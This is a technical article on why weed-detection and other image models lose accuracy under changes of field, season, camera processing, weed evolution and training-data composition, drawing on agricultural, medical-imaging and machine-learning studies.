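A model can lose accuracy in a new field even when the plants look the same. During training, it learns to use any pattern in the images that predicts the label, whether or not the pattern belongs to the plant. Researchers call this shortcut learning. If most weeds in the training images stand beside a dark shadow, the model learns to treat a dark shadow as evidence of a weed. A random test split won't expose the problem, because its images contain the same shadows.

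PlantVillage is a collection of 54,305 photographs of single leaves, most of them diseased, against plain grey or black backgrounds. Models trained on it routinely identify the crop and disease with more than 98% accuracy. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) reduced each photograph to eight background pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides, which show nothing of the disease. A simple classifier trained on these pixels still identified the correct class, out of 38, 49.0% of the time.

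Random guessing among 38 classes would be right 2.6% of the time. Because the classes are unequal in size, always choosing the largest would do better, but still far worse than 49%. As a check, Noyan applied the same method to images of handwritten digits, where the background should contain no useful information. The classifier scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

The likely cause is how people took the photographs. If someone photographs all the leaves with one disease in one session, a classifier can identify the disease from that session's light and background shade. Noyan calls this capture bias, and says that removing the background does not eliminate it, because the same light fell on the leaf. To test this, Noyan trained classifiers on only the blurriness of each image. They scored 11.7% with the whole image and 10.0% with the leaf alone. This is weaker evidence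 than the eight-pixel result, because always naming the largest class could score nearly as well.

The eight-pixel result shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a large network trained on whole photographs uses it. An early PlantVillage model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when the backgrounds were removed, so it did not need them. The same model's accuracy fell from 99% to 31% on photographs from other sources. Capture bias could explain much of that fall, but those photographs also differed from PlantVillage in other ways.

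In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) tried to train a model not to rely on the background. They used 15 of the PlantVillage classes and trained the model on equal numbers of original photographs, leaves on black backgrounds, and leaves on random backgrounds. The model correctly classified 98.97% of the original test images, 96.62% of images showing only the leaf, and 23.58% of images showing only the background. Molhi and colleagues compare the last figure with 6.7%, the accuracy expected from guessing evenly among 15 classes, but always guessing the largest class would be right about 16% of the time. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the shape of the leaf, since cutting it out leaves its outline behind.

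This is good evidence that the finished model relies on the leaf. It is weaker evidence that the special training helped, because Molhi and colleagues report no background-only score from before that training. They also tested only on PlantVillage images. If the light on the leaf reveals which session a photo came from, a model can score 96.62% on leaves shown without a background and still fail on a farm.

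Shadow is the best-documented shortcut in weed detection. In *Weed Detection in Challenging Field Conditions*, Saleh, Hatano and Rahimi Azghadi (2025) trained a classifier to tell whether a quarter of an image contained Guinea grass, a weed of sugarcane. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was a respectable 0.89. The team then mapped the image regions that contributed most to the classifier's answers. Many of these regions were on sharp shadows or the background instead of the weed's leaves.

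The heatmaps have to be interpreted by eye, and they don't show how many of the model's answers would have changed if the shadows had been shorter, or absent on a cloudy day. Saleh and colleagues sorted their images into a clear, well-lit group and a darker group with strong shadows. They report results for the clear group alone and for both groups together, but not for a model trained on one group and tested on the other. The F1 of 0.89 was therefore measured on test images with the same mixture of shadows as the training images.

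A model that relies on a shortcut can lose accuracy after a change that an agronomist would ignore. Low sun need not affect a model that detects weeds from the plant itself, but it can affect one that mainly uses shadows, because the relation between shadow and weed changes with the hour and the weather.

Clues outside the plant can also help. *Fully Convolutional Networks with Sequential Information for Robust Crop and Weed Detection* (2018) describes a network that processes a series of images along the row to use the regular spacing of sown crops. The researchers trained it on sugar beet images taken at Bonn in 2016, then tested it on images from Bonn in 2017 and from Stuttgart. It performed better in the new fields than models without the spacing information. Seed drills space beets in much the same way every year, even though the shadows in the images change by the hour. Spacing would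 be less useful for crops sown by scattering the seed.

### How much of the loss comes from the labels and the camera

The largest of these losses may greatly overstate how much accuracy a sprayer would lose from one season to the next. They come from comparisons between public datasets, which usually differ in who drew the bounding boxes, camera distance and camera type. All three may stay the same when one machine is used in a new season.

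Differences in labelling alone can sharply lower a model's score. Suppose three weeds grow close enough to touch. Annotators for one dataset draw a box around each plant, while annotators for another draw one box around the clump. A model trained on the first dataset finds all three plants, but when it is tested on the second, each of its boxes covers only about a third of the clump, giving an IoU of 0.33. That counts as three false detections and one missed weed, though a sprayer following those boxes would have hit every plant. Annotators also disagree about species, and Saleh and colleagues cite error rates of up to 12% among trained agronomists.

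Scale probably matters even more in the comparison of seven datasets. CornWeed images, taken by cameras on farm vehicles, average 79 labelled plants, including both maize and weeds. ACRE images, taken by a field robot, average 57, while those in CottonWeedDet12, MultiWeedSpecies and PalmerAmaranth average fewer than two. The *Multi-Dataset Benchmark* names four datasets as the best sources for other domains, and all four average fewer than three labelled plants per image. Models trained on close-ups seem to transfer fairly well to other close-ups but badly to wide views. This change in scale doesn't arise for a sprayer whose cameras stay at one height on the boom.

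The experiments can be set side by side according to how much they hold constant:

| What changes | Measure | In-domain | After the change | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset, including camera, scale and labelling | Weeds, mAP50:95 | 0.603 | 0.148 | 75% |
| Crop and field, soybean to cotton | Weeds, mAP50 | 0.374 | 0.075 | 80% |
| Crop and field, cotton to soybean | Weeds, mAP50 | 0.768 | 0.578 | 25% |
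| Paddock | Ryegrass, IoU | 0.635 | 0.576 to 0.584 | 8% to 9% |
| Year | Ryegrass, IoU | 0.635 | 0.544 | 14% |
| Year | Rice, IoU, U-Net | 0.755 | 0.696 | 8% |
| Year | Rice, IoU, terrain model | 0.851 | 0.820 | 4% |

The last column mixes different measures, and mAP50:95 in particular penalises boxes that are slightly out of place. The pattern still supports the objection. Scores fell by between 4% and 14% in a new year when the sensor and the labelling method stayed the same.

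The objection does not account for every large loss. The soybean model lost 80% on cotton, although the drone flew at the same height in the same region. The cotton labels might be less consistent than the soybean labels, which would help explain why even a model trained on them does poorly on cotton. But labels that inconsistent would also be poor training data, and the cotton model did well on soybean.

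Commercial sprayers differ from all these experiments in ways that could make their accuracy losses smaller or larger. Blue River trains on millions of images from many farms, whereas Wang and colleagues had data from two paddocks and *Transferability* used a few hundred drone photographs of each crop. A broader training set should cover more of what appears in a new season. But sprayers work in uncorrected light, on plants of many ages, and sometimes among species that have recently arrived in the district.

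On this evidence, a sprayer that uses the same cameras from one year to the next, in a crop it was trained on, is more likely to lose about a tenth of its score than three-quarters of it. This estimate is extrapolated from results for a drone and a satellite, and nobody seems to have published a figure for a sprayer. For a crop missing from the training set, the soybean model's failure on cotton is a more relevant warning.

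### What images from working sprayers would add

*2SeasonWeedDet8* (2024) is a public dataset that university researchers built to measure how well a weed detector works in a new season. It has 4,734 images from 2021 and 1,930 from 2022, all taken in Mississippi cotton fields and labelled with the same eight weed species, so a detector can be trained on the first year and tested on the second. However, the photographers used smartphones and hand-held digital cameras, so the camera and viewing distance can vary within a season as well as between seasons.

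A larger public dataset from the same university adds Michigan fields and a third year. Deng, Lu and Brainard (2025) trained several detectors on it in *Semi-Supervised Weed Detection in Vegetable Fields*, and the best reached an mAP50 of 0.946. But they split the images at random, so both the training and test sets include all three years. The score therefore doesn't measure how accurate the detector would be in a fourth year.

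The team also collected images in a fourth year, 2024, using a method closer to a farm machine's. It mounted the camera at a fixed height of 70 cm on a wheeled platform, with panels to block daylight and lamps to replace it, and collected 11,496 images in plots of five vegetable crops. These images were unlabelled, so Deng and colleagues could not measure how much accuracy their detectors lost on them. Even with labels, the team could not have isolated the effect of the year, because the camera, lighting and crops had also changed.

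Sprayer manufacturers are in a much better position to measure this loss. Their machines carry the same cameras at roughly the same height over thousands of fields and return to many of them each season. A manufacturer could keep a copy of its 2025 model, run it on labelled images from 2026, and compare the result with its score on images from 2025. It would have to use the same model for both years, because improvements in a newer model could hide the drift.

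The images would also have to be a random sample. Images chosen by the model's confidence, as Blue River's are, are useful for training but give a poor estimate of accuracy, because the company may never see the images that the model confidently got wrong, and difficult images will be over-represented. If the true recall is 0.90, a random sample of 1,000 weeds would be enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points. Weeds in the same image tend to be similar, so the sample would have to be larger than that, and each region and crop would need its own sample.

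No manufacturer appears to have released a labelled set of this kind covering several seasons. The Guinea grass images that Saleh and colleagues used came from a company, AutoWeed, and remain private for commercial reasons. Wang and colleagues promised to release the four years of barley images on publication, which would give other researchers a multi-year set from commercial fields. But those images were taken from 120 metres up, so each pixel covers a patch of ground more than six centimetres wide, and a small weed may fill only one or two pixels.

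## Changes that come from the machine itself

A sprayer's model can receive different images of a field even when the field has not changed. Electronics and software turn the camera sensor's readings into a picture for the model, and any change in that processing changes the picture. The sprayer also changes the field, because only the weeds it misses set seed. Engineers later train new models on images that the old model helped to select.

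### From sensor readings to a picture

A colour camera's sensor is a grid of light detectors, each behind a red, green or blue filter. Each detector measures only one colour, so the raw readings look like a grey picture overlaid with a fine grid. Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, describe seven steps that commonly turn these readings into a colour picture:

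1. Black-level correction subtracts any constant offset in the readings.
2. Demosaicing fills in the two missing colours at each point from the neighbouring detectors.
3. White balance scales the colours so that a neutral surface looks neutral in the current light.
4. Colour correction adjusts hue and saturation.
5. Sharpening reduces blur.
6. Denoising smooths out the graininess that sharpening makes worse.
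7. Gamma correction adjusts how brightness values rise from dark to light.

Many of these steps can use any of several algorithms, which manufacturers have usually tuned for human viewers. A firmware update can change the algorithms without anyone touching the camera. Suppose a yellowing leaf has a red value of 100 and a green value of 110. If an update makes the white balance multiply red by a further 1.15, the red value becomes 115, and the leaf is now more red than green. A person would still recognize the leaf, but a model that works only from these values might not.

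Software then usually shrinks the picture to the size the model expects, and programs do this in different ways. For example, a grass leaf might be one pixel wide with a brightness of 200, on soil with a brightness of 50. One program halves the picture's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, which gives the leaf a brightness of 125. Another keeps every second pixel in each direction, so the leaf either stays at 200 or disappears, depending on where it falls in the grid. A model trained on pictures from the first program may miss thin weeds in pictures from the second.

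Dust changes the light before it reaches the sensor. If a film of dust blocks a fifth of the light and adds 20 units of haze, a leaf with a brightness of 110 and soil with a brightness of 80 become 108 and 84, so the contrast between them falls from 30 to 24. Dust may also affect only one camera. If it halved one camera's recall from 0.90 to 0.45 on a boom with 36 cameras, the boom's overall recall would drop only to 0.89. The farmer might be the first to notice the fault, by seeing a strip of surviving weeds about a metre wide.

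### Twelve versions of the same photograph

Oala and colleagues isolated the effect of image processing by keeping the camera's raw readings and writing the processing steps as explicit functions. They could then produce versions of one photograph that differed only in the chosen step, much like the images two brands of camera might produce from the same readings. Comparing photographs from two cameras rarely isolates this effect, because the scene, the lens and the sensor usually differ too.

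One study used two sets of raw images, one of white blood cells under a microscope and one of cars seen from a drone. The researchers combined three demosaicing methods, two sharpening methods and two denoising methods to make twelve versions of every image. They trained a model on each version and tested it on all twelve. On average, accuracy in classifying blood cells was 0.82 when the test images were processed the same way as the training images and 0.80 when they were not. For marking the cars, intersection over union (IoU) fell from 0.71 to 0.65.

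The second loss is about 8% of the score, roughly what U-Net lost on rice fields from one year to the next, although here neither the scene nor the sensor had changed. Some combinations were much worse than the average. Most of the blood-cell models did badly on one of the twelve versions but adequately on the others. The model trained on that difficult version had the best average over all twelve, 0.83. Similarly, the detector trained on the difficult cotton images did well on soybean.

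These results probably don't cover the changes that matter most to a weed detector. The twelve versions shared the same white balance and colour correction, and colour is one of the main differences between a leaf and soil, or between one plant and another. The method also leaves out the lens and the sensor, so it cannot simulate a dusty lens or a completely new camera.

Engineers more often test a model by adding blur or noise to finished pictures. Oala and colleagues ran a well-known test of this kind at medium severity, and the scores fell much further, to 0.55 for the blood cells and 0.49 for the cars. The size of the gap means little, since a milder setting would have shrunk it, but the rankings are more informative. For the blood cells, the three training versions that did best under realistic processing all fell outside the top three under artificial damage. An engineer who relied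 on the artificial test could therefore have picked the wrong model.

The team also searched directly for harmful settings. Because each step was an explicit function, software could calculate which small adjustments would most increase the model's error. A penalty kept the picture close to the original. The blood-cell model was most sensitive to the black level and the denoising. In one comparison, changes to the blur altered the pixel values almost twice as much as changes to the black level, but reduced accuracy by about a third less. Comparing two pictures by eye is therefore a poor way to judge whether an update is safe for the model.

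The same calculation can improve the processing. When the team adjusted the settings together with the blood-cell model, accuracy on dim images averaged 0.75 over the course of training, compared with 0.54 with fixed settings. Some of the resulting images looked worse to a person. The adjustment made no difference on dim images of cars.

### One model behind three makes of scanner

No sprayer manufacturer seems to have published a comparison of one model on different cameras, but there is a good one from breast screening. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 screening examinations from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The product scores each examination from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning cancer is more likely. The researchers first chose one threshold, 23, for all three makes of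 scanner, and then a separate one for each.

| Scanner | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Cancers flagged at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 27 of 35 |

At the shared threshold, the product flagged about 90% of the cancers on Siemens and GE images but only 66% on Philips images. Each scanner was used on different women, so differences between patients could explain part of the gap. But Philips images still scored about ten points lower after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and medical history. An executive at the product's maker told them that the company had trained it on about six million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

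Lowering the threshold for Philips images recovered four of the twelve missed cancers. Changing the threshold does not change how the model ranks images by score. If a camera change disrupts that ranking, a new threshold can correct only some of the errors, and the model needs new training images.

A similar fault in a sprayer could look like an improvement, because a sprayer that misses more weeds also uses less herbicide. Measuring herbicide savings alone would therefore not show whether the model works equally well with the higher-resolution cameras on John Deere's newest sprayers.

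Updating a scanner's software can also change the AI's scores. When a screening service in north-east Scotland upgraded the software on its mammography machines, the share of women whom another commercial AI product would have recalled roughly tripled. The AI had not changed, and the radiologists who read the images first recalled about the same share of women as before.

Machines get new software over time, so the effects of an upgrade are easy to confuse with those of a change in the world. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) sorted about 40,000 mammography examinations by scanner and software, and found many software versions even among examinations from one manufacturer's scanners. It recommends taking the software version into account when building a training set. The equivalent for a sprayer would be to store the camera type, firmware version and resize method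 with every image. If accuracy fell in June, engineers could then check whether machines with old firmware had lost accuracy too.

With raw readings, they could run a better test by processing the same labelled readings with the old and new firmware and comparing the scores before releasing the update. For a new lens or sensor, they would have to mount the old and new cameras on one boom and photograph the same plants.

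### Weeds that look like the crop

A sprayer may slowly change the weeds in a field. In the journal *Weed Research* in 2023, the weed scientist Guy Coleman and colleagues argued that camera-guided weeding could favour weeds that resemble the crop. Their argument assumes that plants of one weed species vary in appearance, that they pass some of this variation on to their offspring, and that the detector misses crop-like plants more often than others, so these plants leave more seed. If all three hold, each generation of weeds will look more like the crop than the last.

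Biologists call this crop mimicry. *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, an article from the American weed-management network GROW, explains the three roles in Coleman's account. The crop is the model, the weed is the mimic, and the dupe is whoever or whatever fails to tell them apart. The dupe was usually a person with a hoe in the past but can now be an algorithm.

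The best-known precedent is barnyardgrass, a weed of rice. People who weeded rice by hand pulled up the plants that stood out and left those they mistook for rice. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* is an account by a rice breeder who wondered why the weed looked so much like the crop. In 2017 the breeder's laboratory grew more than 800 samples of barnyardgrass from across China in one paddy, with three plantings of each, and grew about 250 of them again the next year. Because the samples grew together, differences in soil or weather could not fully explain the differences in their appearance.

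*Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives false flax as another example. This weed resembles cultivated flax, ripens at a similar time and has seeds of a similar size. Similar seeds would help it pass through seed cleaning and be sown again with the flax, so a weed can benefit from resembling a crop without deceiving a human eye.

Hand weeding had a very long time to work, however. Coleman's reply, reported by GROW, is that farmers will use image-based weeding over far larger areas, and more often, than the hand weeding that probably produced the mimics in rice. A rough calculation shows why time may matter less than it seems. Suppose a detector finds 95% of ordinary ryegrass plants in wheat but only 80% of a wheat-like type. The survival rates are then 5% and 20%, so the odds that a surviving plant is wheat-like are four times the odds before spraying:

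$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times \left(\frac{0.20}{0.05}\right)^n$$

If one plant in 1,000 is wheat-like at the start, about half are wheat-like after five generations, and the detector's overall recall falls from 95% to about 87%. Higher accuracy on ordinary weeds can speed up the evolution of unusual ones. If the detector found only 60% of ordinary plants and 45% of wheat-like ones, the gap would still be 15 points, but the odds of a plant being wheat-like would multiply by only 1.4 per generation.

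Mimicry would evolve more slowly in real fields. The calculation assumes that wheat-like plants have wheat-like offspring, but ryegrass plants cross with their neighbours. Seeds from earlier years also keep germinating. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the detector misses these plants because of how they look. A weed that escapes because a wheat leaf hid it from the camera is no more likely than other weeds to have wheat-like offspring. If most escapes are accidents of this kind, selection for mimicry will be weak. Nobody seems to have published what share of escapes from commercial sprayers is accidental.

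The second premise has better support. When GROW interviewed Coleman, the team was in the early stages of greenhouse experiments, using an algorithm that classified each plant as wheat or annual ryegrass and then crossing ryegrass plants. Results followed in a doctoral thesis. Coleman (2024), in *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems*, reports that two generations of selection made ryegrass more wheat-like in shape, with a heritability of 0.43. Plant breeders use this number to predict the response to selection:

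$$R = h^2 S$$

*S* is the difference between the selected parents and the population they came from, *h*² is the heritability, and *R* is the expected change in the next generation. If the parents are 10 points more wheat-like than average on a scale of shape, their offspring should be about 4.3 points more wheat-like than that average. The thesis describes this as the first experimental demonstration of its kind.

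Ryegrass can evolve to look more like wheat under deliberate selection, at least in a greenhouse. No field results appear to have been published, so it is unclear whether a camera-guided sprayer selects strongly enough to cause the same change in a field. Researchers could test this by comparing ryegrass seed from land sprayed this way with seed from neighbouring land where the farmer sprays everything. They would have to grow both in the same greenhouse and run the same detector on the seedlings, or they could mistake the effect of a dry spring for evolution.

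The main reply in the GROW article comes from Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, who says that computers do not get tired or bored and can use infrared or multispectral sensors, which may distinguish a weed from the crop even if the two look alike to a person. His point about sensors is strong, because a ryegrass plant that has come to resemble wheat in shape and colour need not reflect infrared light as wheat does. But plants may also vary in how they reflect infrared light, and selection could then act on that trait. His point about tiredness partly supports Coleman, because different people overlook different weeds, while a single model makes the same mistakes on every farm that uses it and so selects in the same direction everywhere.

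Engineers can also retrain the model on the weeds it has been missing. This should work well against weeds that the model misses because of a quirk, since the next version will probably have different quirks. It works less well as the weed comes to look more like the crop. Suppose that one in 100 plants with a certain appearance used to be ryegrass rather than wheat, and now one in five is. The correct label for that appearance has become less certain, which is a concept shift. A retrained model can give the new probability, but if the camera records nothing that separates the two plants, the sprayer will still have to spray some wheat or leave some ryegrass.

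In the GROW article, Coleman advises against relying on any one method and recommends checking that different methods do not depend on the same algorithm. If one detector guides both the hoe and the sprayer, a plant it misses escapes both. Adding a herbicide that kills 90% of all ryegrass regardless of appearance reduces the number of mimics, but the odds in the simple calculation above still quadruple. Spraying the whole field every other year would interrupt the selection. Rotating to a broad-leaved crop might also interrupt it, because looking like wheat would not help a weed there.

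### What the sprayer removes from its own record

The sprayer's decisions also affect what engineers can learn from its data. A photograph taken before spraying can still show whether a plant was a weed, but once the plant is dead, nobody can find out whether it would have reduced the yield. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

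Suppose a manufacturer wants its sprayer to ignore weeds that are too small or emerge too late to do harm. In a field with 1,000 weeds, the model sprays 700 and leaves 300 that it rates as harmless. At harvest, 15 of those 300 turn out to have reduced the yield. That 5% rate applies only to the weeds left unsprayed, not to the whole field, because the model had already removed the weeds it rated as harmful. The number of harmful weeds in the field could be anywhere from 15, if none of the sprayed weeds would have reduced the yield, to 715, if all of them would have.

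The manufacturer can narrow this range by leaving a few randomly chosen plants unsprayed. If it left 35 of the 700 unsprayed and 14 of them reduced the yield, the best estimate would be 280 harmful weeds among the 700, or 295 in the whole field. The trial would leave those 14 harmful weeds in the field, which may be acceptable for most species but not for Palmer amaranth. No one could run such a trial on a driverless tractor, because the tractor would have to keep driving towards people on randomly chosen occasions.

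The screening results have the same weakness. Blum and colleagues could count only cancers that radiologists found or that doctors diagnosed within a year of the examination. Any other cancer would count as a healthy case, and if the AI flagged it, the flag would count as a false alarm.

Blue River's practice of choosing uploads by the model's confidence adds a second filter. Imagine 10,000 plants, of which the model is unsure about 500 and confident about the rest:

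| | Plants | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Confident | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 295 | 2.95% |

If the sprayer uploads only low-confidence images, the sample has an error rate of 40%, more than 13 times the true rate. It also leaves out 95 of the 295 errors, and uploading more low-confidence images would never reveal them. These missing errors could include the weeds that look most like wheat, which the model classifies as wheat with high confidence. Importance weighting cannot correct for the omission, because the sample contains no high-confidence images to weight.

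Adding one in 100 of the confident cases, chosen at random, and counting each 100 times would make the correction possible. But 95 such images would contain only about one error, so the estimate would vary widely from sample to sample, and the manufacturer would need many more images. Someone also has to label them, and harm to the yield can be labelled only at harvest.

### When predictions change what they predict

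Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general definition that covers the sprayer's effects on its own field. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In ordinary machine learning, engineers look for weights θ that give the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution, D(θ), depends on the model in use, so the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

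$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

In this formula, *z* is an input paired with its correct answer, and ℓ is the loss. Changing θ changes both the model's predictions and the cases it will be used on. Dust and firmware do not fit the definition because they alter the data regardless of what the model predicts.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the data that its own use produces:

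$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta^*)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Suppose a farmer uses a model's forecast of weeds per square metre to set the herbicide dose, and a forecast of θ leads to an actual density of 20 − 0.5θ. If the model forecasts 20, the farmer sprays heavily and 10 weeds survive. Engineers retrain the model on that result and it forecasts 10, so the farmer sprays less and 15 weeds survive. The next forecasts are 15, 12.5 and 13.75, and they settle at about 13.3, where retraining on the new data gives the same model again. If each extra weed in the forecast removed more than one weed from the field, the swings would grow instead of shrinking.

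The paper proves a general version of this result. Repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means it has a single, well-defined lowest point. A neural network's loss does not have that shape, so the proof does not guarantee convergence for a weed detector.

A sprayer's ordinary success can also be performative, meaning that it changes the data the model later receives. A sprayer that controls weeds well makes them rarer, and this label shift alone lowers its precision. Mimicry, in which weeds evolve to resemble the crop, takes longer. Under the basic definition of performativity, the data depend only on the model now in use, but the weeds in a field also depend on the models that selected their ancestors and on seed that has lain in the soil since before the farmer bought the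 machine.

A model can also be stable without being useful. If the only ryegrass left in a wheat field were indistinguishable from wheat in every wavelength the camera records, retraining would change nothing, because no model could do better on those images. The ryegrass would keep setting seed.

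## When the training set itself changes

When engineers retrain a weed detector, they rarely use exactly the same images as last time. They may have added photographs from new farms, corrected old labels, deleted poor images or moved some from training to testing. Any of these changes can affect how the next model behaves, and some also alter the test used to judge it. A public collection of wheat photographs went through all four kinds of change within about a year.

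### Two versions of a wheat dataset

Plant breeders count wheat heads, the part of the plant that bears the grain, because the number per square metre is a major component of yield. They still do much of this by hand, with errors of around 10%, according to *Global Wheat Head Detection (GWHD) Dataset*, the paper that introduced the collection. The first version, from 2020, had 193,634 labelled heads in 4,700 images from seven countries. On Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, 2,245 teams competed to build the best head detector with it. The contest revealed inconsistent labels and an unbalanced test set.

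In *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021*, David, Serouart and colleagues (2021) describe the repaired version. They removed a few poor images, and a company called Human in the Loop corrected the labels. They also added 1,722 images, mostly from five new countries, which brought the total to 275,187 heads.

The new total is 81,553 heads higher than in 2020, and the paper's abstract gives this as the number of heads added. However, the paper's table lists 91,414 heads in the new images. It lists 183,773 in the images kept from 2020, about 9,900 fewer than the first version's total, although only a couple of images had been dropped. If both totals are right, the relabelling removed about one box in twenty from the old images, which the growth in the overall total hides. A detector that had learned the first annotators' habits would score differently on the new labels even if it marked the same heads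 as before.

David and colleagues also redefined the domains. In 2020, a domain was all the images from one place and one sensor, whatever the growth stage, even though young heads are partly hidden in the leaf sheath and ripe ones bend and overlap. In the 2021 version, a domain is a set of images of the same plot, taken in one session with the same equipment. One subset from Queensland became six domains, and the collection now has 47.

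Redrawing the domains changes no image or label, but it does change the scores, because the 2021 contest used a new metric. The old one averaged over all test images, so the domains with the most images dominated it. The new one averages within each domain first:

$$a = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{WDA} = \frac{A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_D}{D}$$

Here *a* is the accuracy on one image, *TP* is the number of heads found, *FP* the number of false detections and *FN* the number of heads missed. *A*<sub>1</sub> is the mean of *a* over the images in the first domain, and the other domains' accuracies are defined the same way. The weighted domain accuracy (WDA) is the mean of these accuracies over all *D* domains.

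Suppose a detector has an accuracy of 0.8 on 900 images from one domain and 0.4 on 100 images from another. Its average accuracy is 0.76 over images but 0.60 over domains. A second detector that scores 0.74 and 0.60 on the same two domains averages 0.73 over images and 0.67 over domains, so which detector ranks higher depends on the average used.

In *Global Wheat Head Detection Challenges*, David, Ogidi and colleagues (2023) found that the contest's design influenced which solutions won. David and colleagues point out that in the 2020 contest, averaging the score over all images gave the largest datasets, including one from Japan, too much influence on the overall score.

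The domain average is the better guide to performance on an unfamiliar farm, but small domains make it erratic. One Queensland domain with 39 heads in 16 images would count as much as a Swiss domain with 49,603 heads. Splitting a domain also multiplies its weight, so the Queensland subset that became six domains would count six times instead of once.

Finally, David and colleagues moved 200 images from Saskatchewan, Canada, out of the training data and into the validation and test data. A detector from 2020 may therefore have been trained on images that are now in the test data, which would inflate its score.

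Scores from 2020 and 2021 thus differ in training images, test images, labels, domains and formula, so comparing them is almost useless for judging whether detectors improved. To find out, someone would have to run an old and a new detector on the same images, with the same labels and metric, leaving out the Saskatchewan images and any others that either detector had trained on.

### When more images make a model worse

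Adding data often helps, and the best evidence from weed detection is mildly encouraging. Besides training a separate model on each of seven datasets, the researchers behind *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* trained one model on all seven together. The fair comparison is with the separate models that also treated all weeds as one class, as the pooled model apparently did:

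| Test images | Model trained on that dataset alone | Model trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Weeds (garden weeds) | 0.815 | 0.828 |
| PalmerAmaranth | 0.723 | 0.765 |
| CottonWeedDet12 | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| Mean of all seven datasets | 0.603 | 0.623 |

The scores are mAP50:95. These means rose slightly with pooling, though it may still have done mild harm on some datasets, as the benchmark's discussion warns. The average for the other four datasets must also have risen slightly, from about 0.45 to 0.47, but the score on one of them could still have fallen.

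The pooled model was trained on images from every dataset in the test, so the result does not show how it would perform on an eighth. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) trained models on two datasets of eye photographs, separately and together, and tested them on a third that was not used in training. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models trained on both datasets scored 0.048 lower than those trained on the better dataset alone. In practice, identifying the better dataset requires labelled images from the third.

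One reason for such losses is that new data change the mixture. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, consider a small source that closely matches the conditions of use and a large one that does not. If the distances of the two sources from those conditions simply averaged, the distance of the combined training set would be

$$\delta_{\text{mix}} = \frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_1 + \left(1-\frac{n_1}{n}\right)\delta_2$$

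where *n*<sub>1</sub> of the *n* examples come from the small source. With 1,000 images at a distance of 0.1 and 9,000 at a distance of 0.5, the result is 0.46. Real distances do not average so neatly, but for the family of measures that Shen and colleagues use, the average is an upper limit. The training set is ten times as large but may match the field much less well, and whether accuracy rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger.

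They tested this on intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals, using models that predict which patients will die. For one hospital, a simple model trained on the hospital's own records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

Shen and colleagues measured similarity by training a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. They considered hospitals less similar when the classifier could do this more easily. A sprayer manufacturer could compare farms this way before adding their images to its training set. The method is only a rough guide, since its correlation with the change in performance between pairs of hospitals was about −0.3. The type of model also matters. At another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with records from the three least similar hospitals.

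It also matters whether new data replace old data or are added to them. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), researchers trained language models on a fixed total amount of text, so each new language reduced the share of the others. When they kept the amount of text in the existing languages constant, adding languages did not necessarily hurt performance in those languages. By analogy, a manufacturer that adds wheat images should keep all its soybean images rather than replace some of them. But a weed detector is far smaller than a language model and may have less capacity to learn both crops.

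### False clues created by pooling

Suppose farm A has red soil and 40% of its image patches contain weeds, while farm B has pale soil and only 5% do. Within either farm, soil colour doesn't help predict weeds. But in the combined training set, a patch with red soil is eight times as likely to contain a weed as one with pale soil. A model that learns this pattern will tend to spray crops on farm A and miss weeds on farm B, even though the images and labels from both farms are correct.

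Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found this problem in chest X-rays. They trained models to recognise a disease using one hospital's images, then using the same images plus a second hospital's, and tested both models on images from both hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital and recorded the lowest of the four results. Adding the second hospital's images reduced this lowest accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diseases (43%). This is surprising because the test included images from the second hospital.

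The model could easily learn to recognise the hospital. A network could separate two of the datasets from the other two almost perfectly using only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of the image. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for images where the hospital was a correct clue to the disease and fell where it was misleading. But part of the loss may arise simply because adding a hospital where a disease is rare makes a model less likely to report that disease at either hospital. A lower threshold for reporting it could recover some of the missed cases.

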